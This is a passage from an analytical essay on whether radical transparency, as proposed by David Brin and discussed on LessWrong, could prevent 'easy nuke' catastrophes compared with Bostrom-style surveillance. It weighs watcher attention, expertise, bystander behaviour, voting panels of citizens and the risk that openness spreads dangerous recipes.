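*The Transparent Society: A radical transformation that we should probably undergo*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, ranks stopping most "easy nuke" dangers first among the advantages of openness. In its example, someone discovers how to make a species-ending virus with common laboratory equipment. Biotechnology workers could watch one another and notice who had read about the method, kept copies, seemed unusually moody or went to the laboratory at three in the morning. Humanity might then survive even if every government failed to recognize the threat.

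Asking colleagues to watch one another is a better plan than asking the general public to watch, because colleagues know what normal work looks like. But late nights are common in research, and Bruce Ivins's late nights in the lab looked suspicious only after the anthrax letters.

Several commenters on LessWrong thought the plan would fail for political reasons. One expected ordinary people to become fully visible while those at the top stayed exempt for reasons of national security. The essay's author replied that society should then undo the whole scheme. But by then the exempt people could watch anyone who tried. Another commenter asked how much it helps to watch the police when they still have all the guns, and gave Hong Kong as an example.

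The author later added a difficulty raised by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. If everyone can see how you voted, somebody can pay or punish you for it. Brin's citizens would need free elections to remove bad officials, so even a very open society would probably have to keep the ballot secret.

The objection most relevant to prevention was that people have limited attention and imagination, and only one plotter has to escape notice. The author answered that openness would be "fairly reliable" against easy nukes, conceded that this was not reliable enough, and saw no better alternative. The author also wrote that if transparency turns out badly, governments must still adopt the surveillance Bostrom describes. Anyone who accepts that can't use the dangers of state surveillance as a decisive argument for openness.

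### From seeing to stopping

Openness can stop an attack only if somebody looks at the right person, recognizes what he is doing, and reports it or intervenes in time.

The first shortage is of people's time to watch one another. If everyone in the world spent ten minutes a day watching one randomly chosen person during that person's 16 waking hours, someone who assembled a weapon in an hour would have only about a 7 per cent chance of having even one viewer during that time. When Switch asked who would find the time to watch, Brin suggested groups that hire watchers, or automation. Both are reasonable, but either would again leave a small number of people choosing what everyone else sees, or writing the software that chooses it.

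Viewers' expertise would matter more than their number. People would view a team of five building a catastrophic biological weapon about 1,800 times in a year. If one viewing in ten showed something incriminating and one viewer in 1,000 could recognize it, the chance that anyone would recognize it would be about 17 per cent. If the viewers were biologists and one in ten could recognize the evidence, someone almost certainly would, provided their mistakes were independent.

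Threats are harder to recognise when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did, and real plots would be far rarer than that.

Crowds can be very good at finding something obvious. In 2009 the American defence research agency DARPA placed ten large red balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to find them all. The balloons were easy to recognise, and nobody was trying to hide them. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which shared the prize money with people who helped, found all ten in under nine hours.

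A more realistic test took place in Texas, where the state paid for cameras on the Mexican border and let anyone watch them online. More than 100,000 people signed up. In 2010 *The Texas Tribune* reported that the cameras had led to 26 arrests at a cost of about $4 million. The cameras may also have deterred some smugglers, who would not appear in the arrest count. Still, the viewers helped catch very few people, even though the task required no technical knowledge.

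People on the spot have a better record of detecting plots. Kevin Strom and colleagues (2010) examined terrorist plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009 and found that the first clues came from the police or the public in more than 80 per cent of the foiled plots. That figure doesn't separate the police from the public, and it covers only foiled plots, which were more likely to have been noticed. The public's clues often came from ordinary contact, as they do when attackers tell a friend what they intend, and such contact requires no cameras.

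Whether people act on what they see depends on the setting. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85 per cent of students who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure sought help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. A video with a million possible viewers might make each of them feel even less responsible. But when Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied camera footage of 219 real street conflicts in three countries, they found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, though those bystanders were present and could see that something was wrong.

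Brin admits that an open society could oppress itself, with 51 per cent of people openly voting to suppress the other 49. His answer in the *Transparent Society & Sousveillance* seminar is a culture that dislikes nosiness more than anything else. People in such a culture would leave eccentrics alone, but they would also be slow to ask a neighbour what he was doing with glass, metal and a battery.

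Someone also needs the authority to intervene. If only the police have it, an open society depends on police response times just as a closed one does. If neighbours have it too, help may arrive sooner, but Brin acknowledges that a good posse can turn into a gang of vigilantes. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users wrongly named a missing student as a suspect. In the earlier example of continuous screening, software raised 8,000 false alarms a day worldwide. If armed neighbours responded to one in 100 of them, they would confront nearly 30,000 innocent people a year.

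### A panel of 100 citizens

Bostrom's panel of 100 randomly chosen citizens would settle who looks. It takes ten votes to alert the authorities. If each citizen has a chance *p* of recognizing a real threat, and they judge independently, the chance that at least ten do is the sum of

C(100, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*)

for every *k* from 10 to 100, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 100. The last column below shows what happens if their errors are correlated. It assumes that each citizen has a 40 per cent chance of recognizing some threats and no chance of recognizing the rest, with the same average as in the first column.

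| Average chance that a citizen recognizes the threat | Panel alerts the authorities, independent errors | Panel alerts the authorities, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 55% | 25% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 50% |

If each member of a panel missed four threats out of five, and their errors were independent, the panel would miss about one threat in 430. If the software sent all of the 8,000 attempts assumed earlier to a panel, about 19 would get through. This miss rate meets the easy-nukes standard of one in 80. To meet the bio-doom standard of one in 800,000, each member would have to recognise about 29 per cent of threats.

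Correlated errors undo this at the higher rates. In the bottom row, half of all threats are ones that no citizen recognizes, so increasing the panel to 1,000 people would not help. At 5 per cent, correlation improves the result, because the few recognizable threats then get many votes. Random citizens would probably make strongly correlated errors about biology, since most of them lack the same training and all of them would see the same clip. A panel of biologists would do better, but it would give a small profession much of the power that Bostrom's suggestion spreads among the public.

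The panel also has to dismiss harmless clips. It would forward only about one in 13 million of them if each citizen wrongly flagged 1 per cent, but more than half if each flagged 10 per cent. If errors were independent, lowering the threshold to a single vote would catch 99.4 per cent of threats even if each citizen recognised only 5 per cent of them. But the panel would then forward 63 per cent of harmless clips if each citizen wrongly flagged 1 per cent.

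The workload would be light. With 8,000 alarms a day, each person in the world would serve about once every 27 years. Almost nobody would ever see a real plot, so the authorities would have to mix in simulated ones to keep people alert and measure how well they did. The authorities would also have to wait for the votes, which might take too long in the easy-nukes case.

### When everyone can see the recipe

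An open society would also show everyone how to make the weapon. Anyone could look into the laboratory that discovered it, or replay the recording of the first person who built one. Later attackers would learn even from failed attempts.

Suppose that secrecy would limit the recipe to 80 of the 8,000 people willing to use it, and that state surveillance would stop 90 per cent of attempts, so that eight succeed. If openness gave all 8,000 the recipe, it would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts to achieve the same result. Bostrom expects such a secret to leak anyway. Openness would add little danger if the leak came within a month, but it might be catastrophic if secrecy would last ten years and a defence could be ready by then.

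The futurist Jamais Cascio argued for openness in *Open the Future*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He thought people who wish to do harm would get dangerous technologies despite any restrictions, and that the same knowledge would also help others build defences. The response to Covid-19 supports the second point. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. But regulators didn't authorize the vaccine until December, and an attacker with a recipe might need much less time. With easy nukes, open knowledge would help attackers, and there might be no defence for others to build.

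A compromise would be to make everything public except hazardous knowledge. The public might see who enters a high-risk laboratory and how long they stay, while only qualified inspectors see the experiments. Citizens could check how many alarms the inspectors received and how quickly they responded. This form of structured transparency could work where the dangerous activity takes place in a few known buildings.

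But somebody would have to decide what counts as hazardous, keep the list secret and punish people who published anything on it. Those censors would be an elite that the public could not fully watch, which is what Brin wanted to avoid. They could also hide embarrassing facts by calling them dangerous. The public would have to trust them most in the places where a plot was most likely.

In the easy-nukes case, excluding the recipe from public view could reveal it. Software would have to recognize the forbidden arrangement in any kitchen and blur it before the neighbours saw it. The blur would alert them that someone was building a bomb. But an attacker could also learn the recipe by moving the glass and metal around until the blur appeared. Bostrom's officers would have a similar problem, since a wearer warned by the tag would learn that he was getting close.
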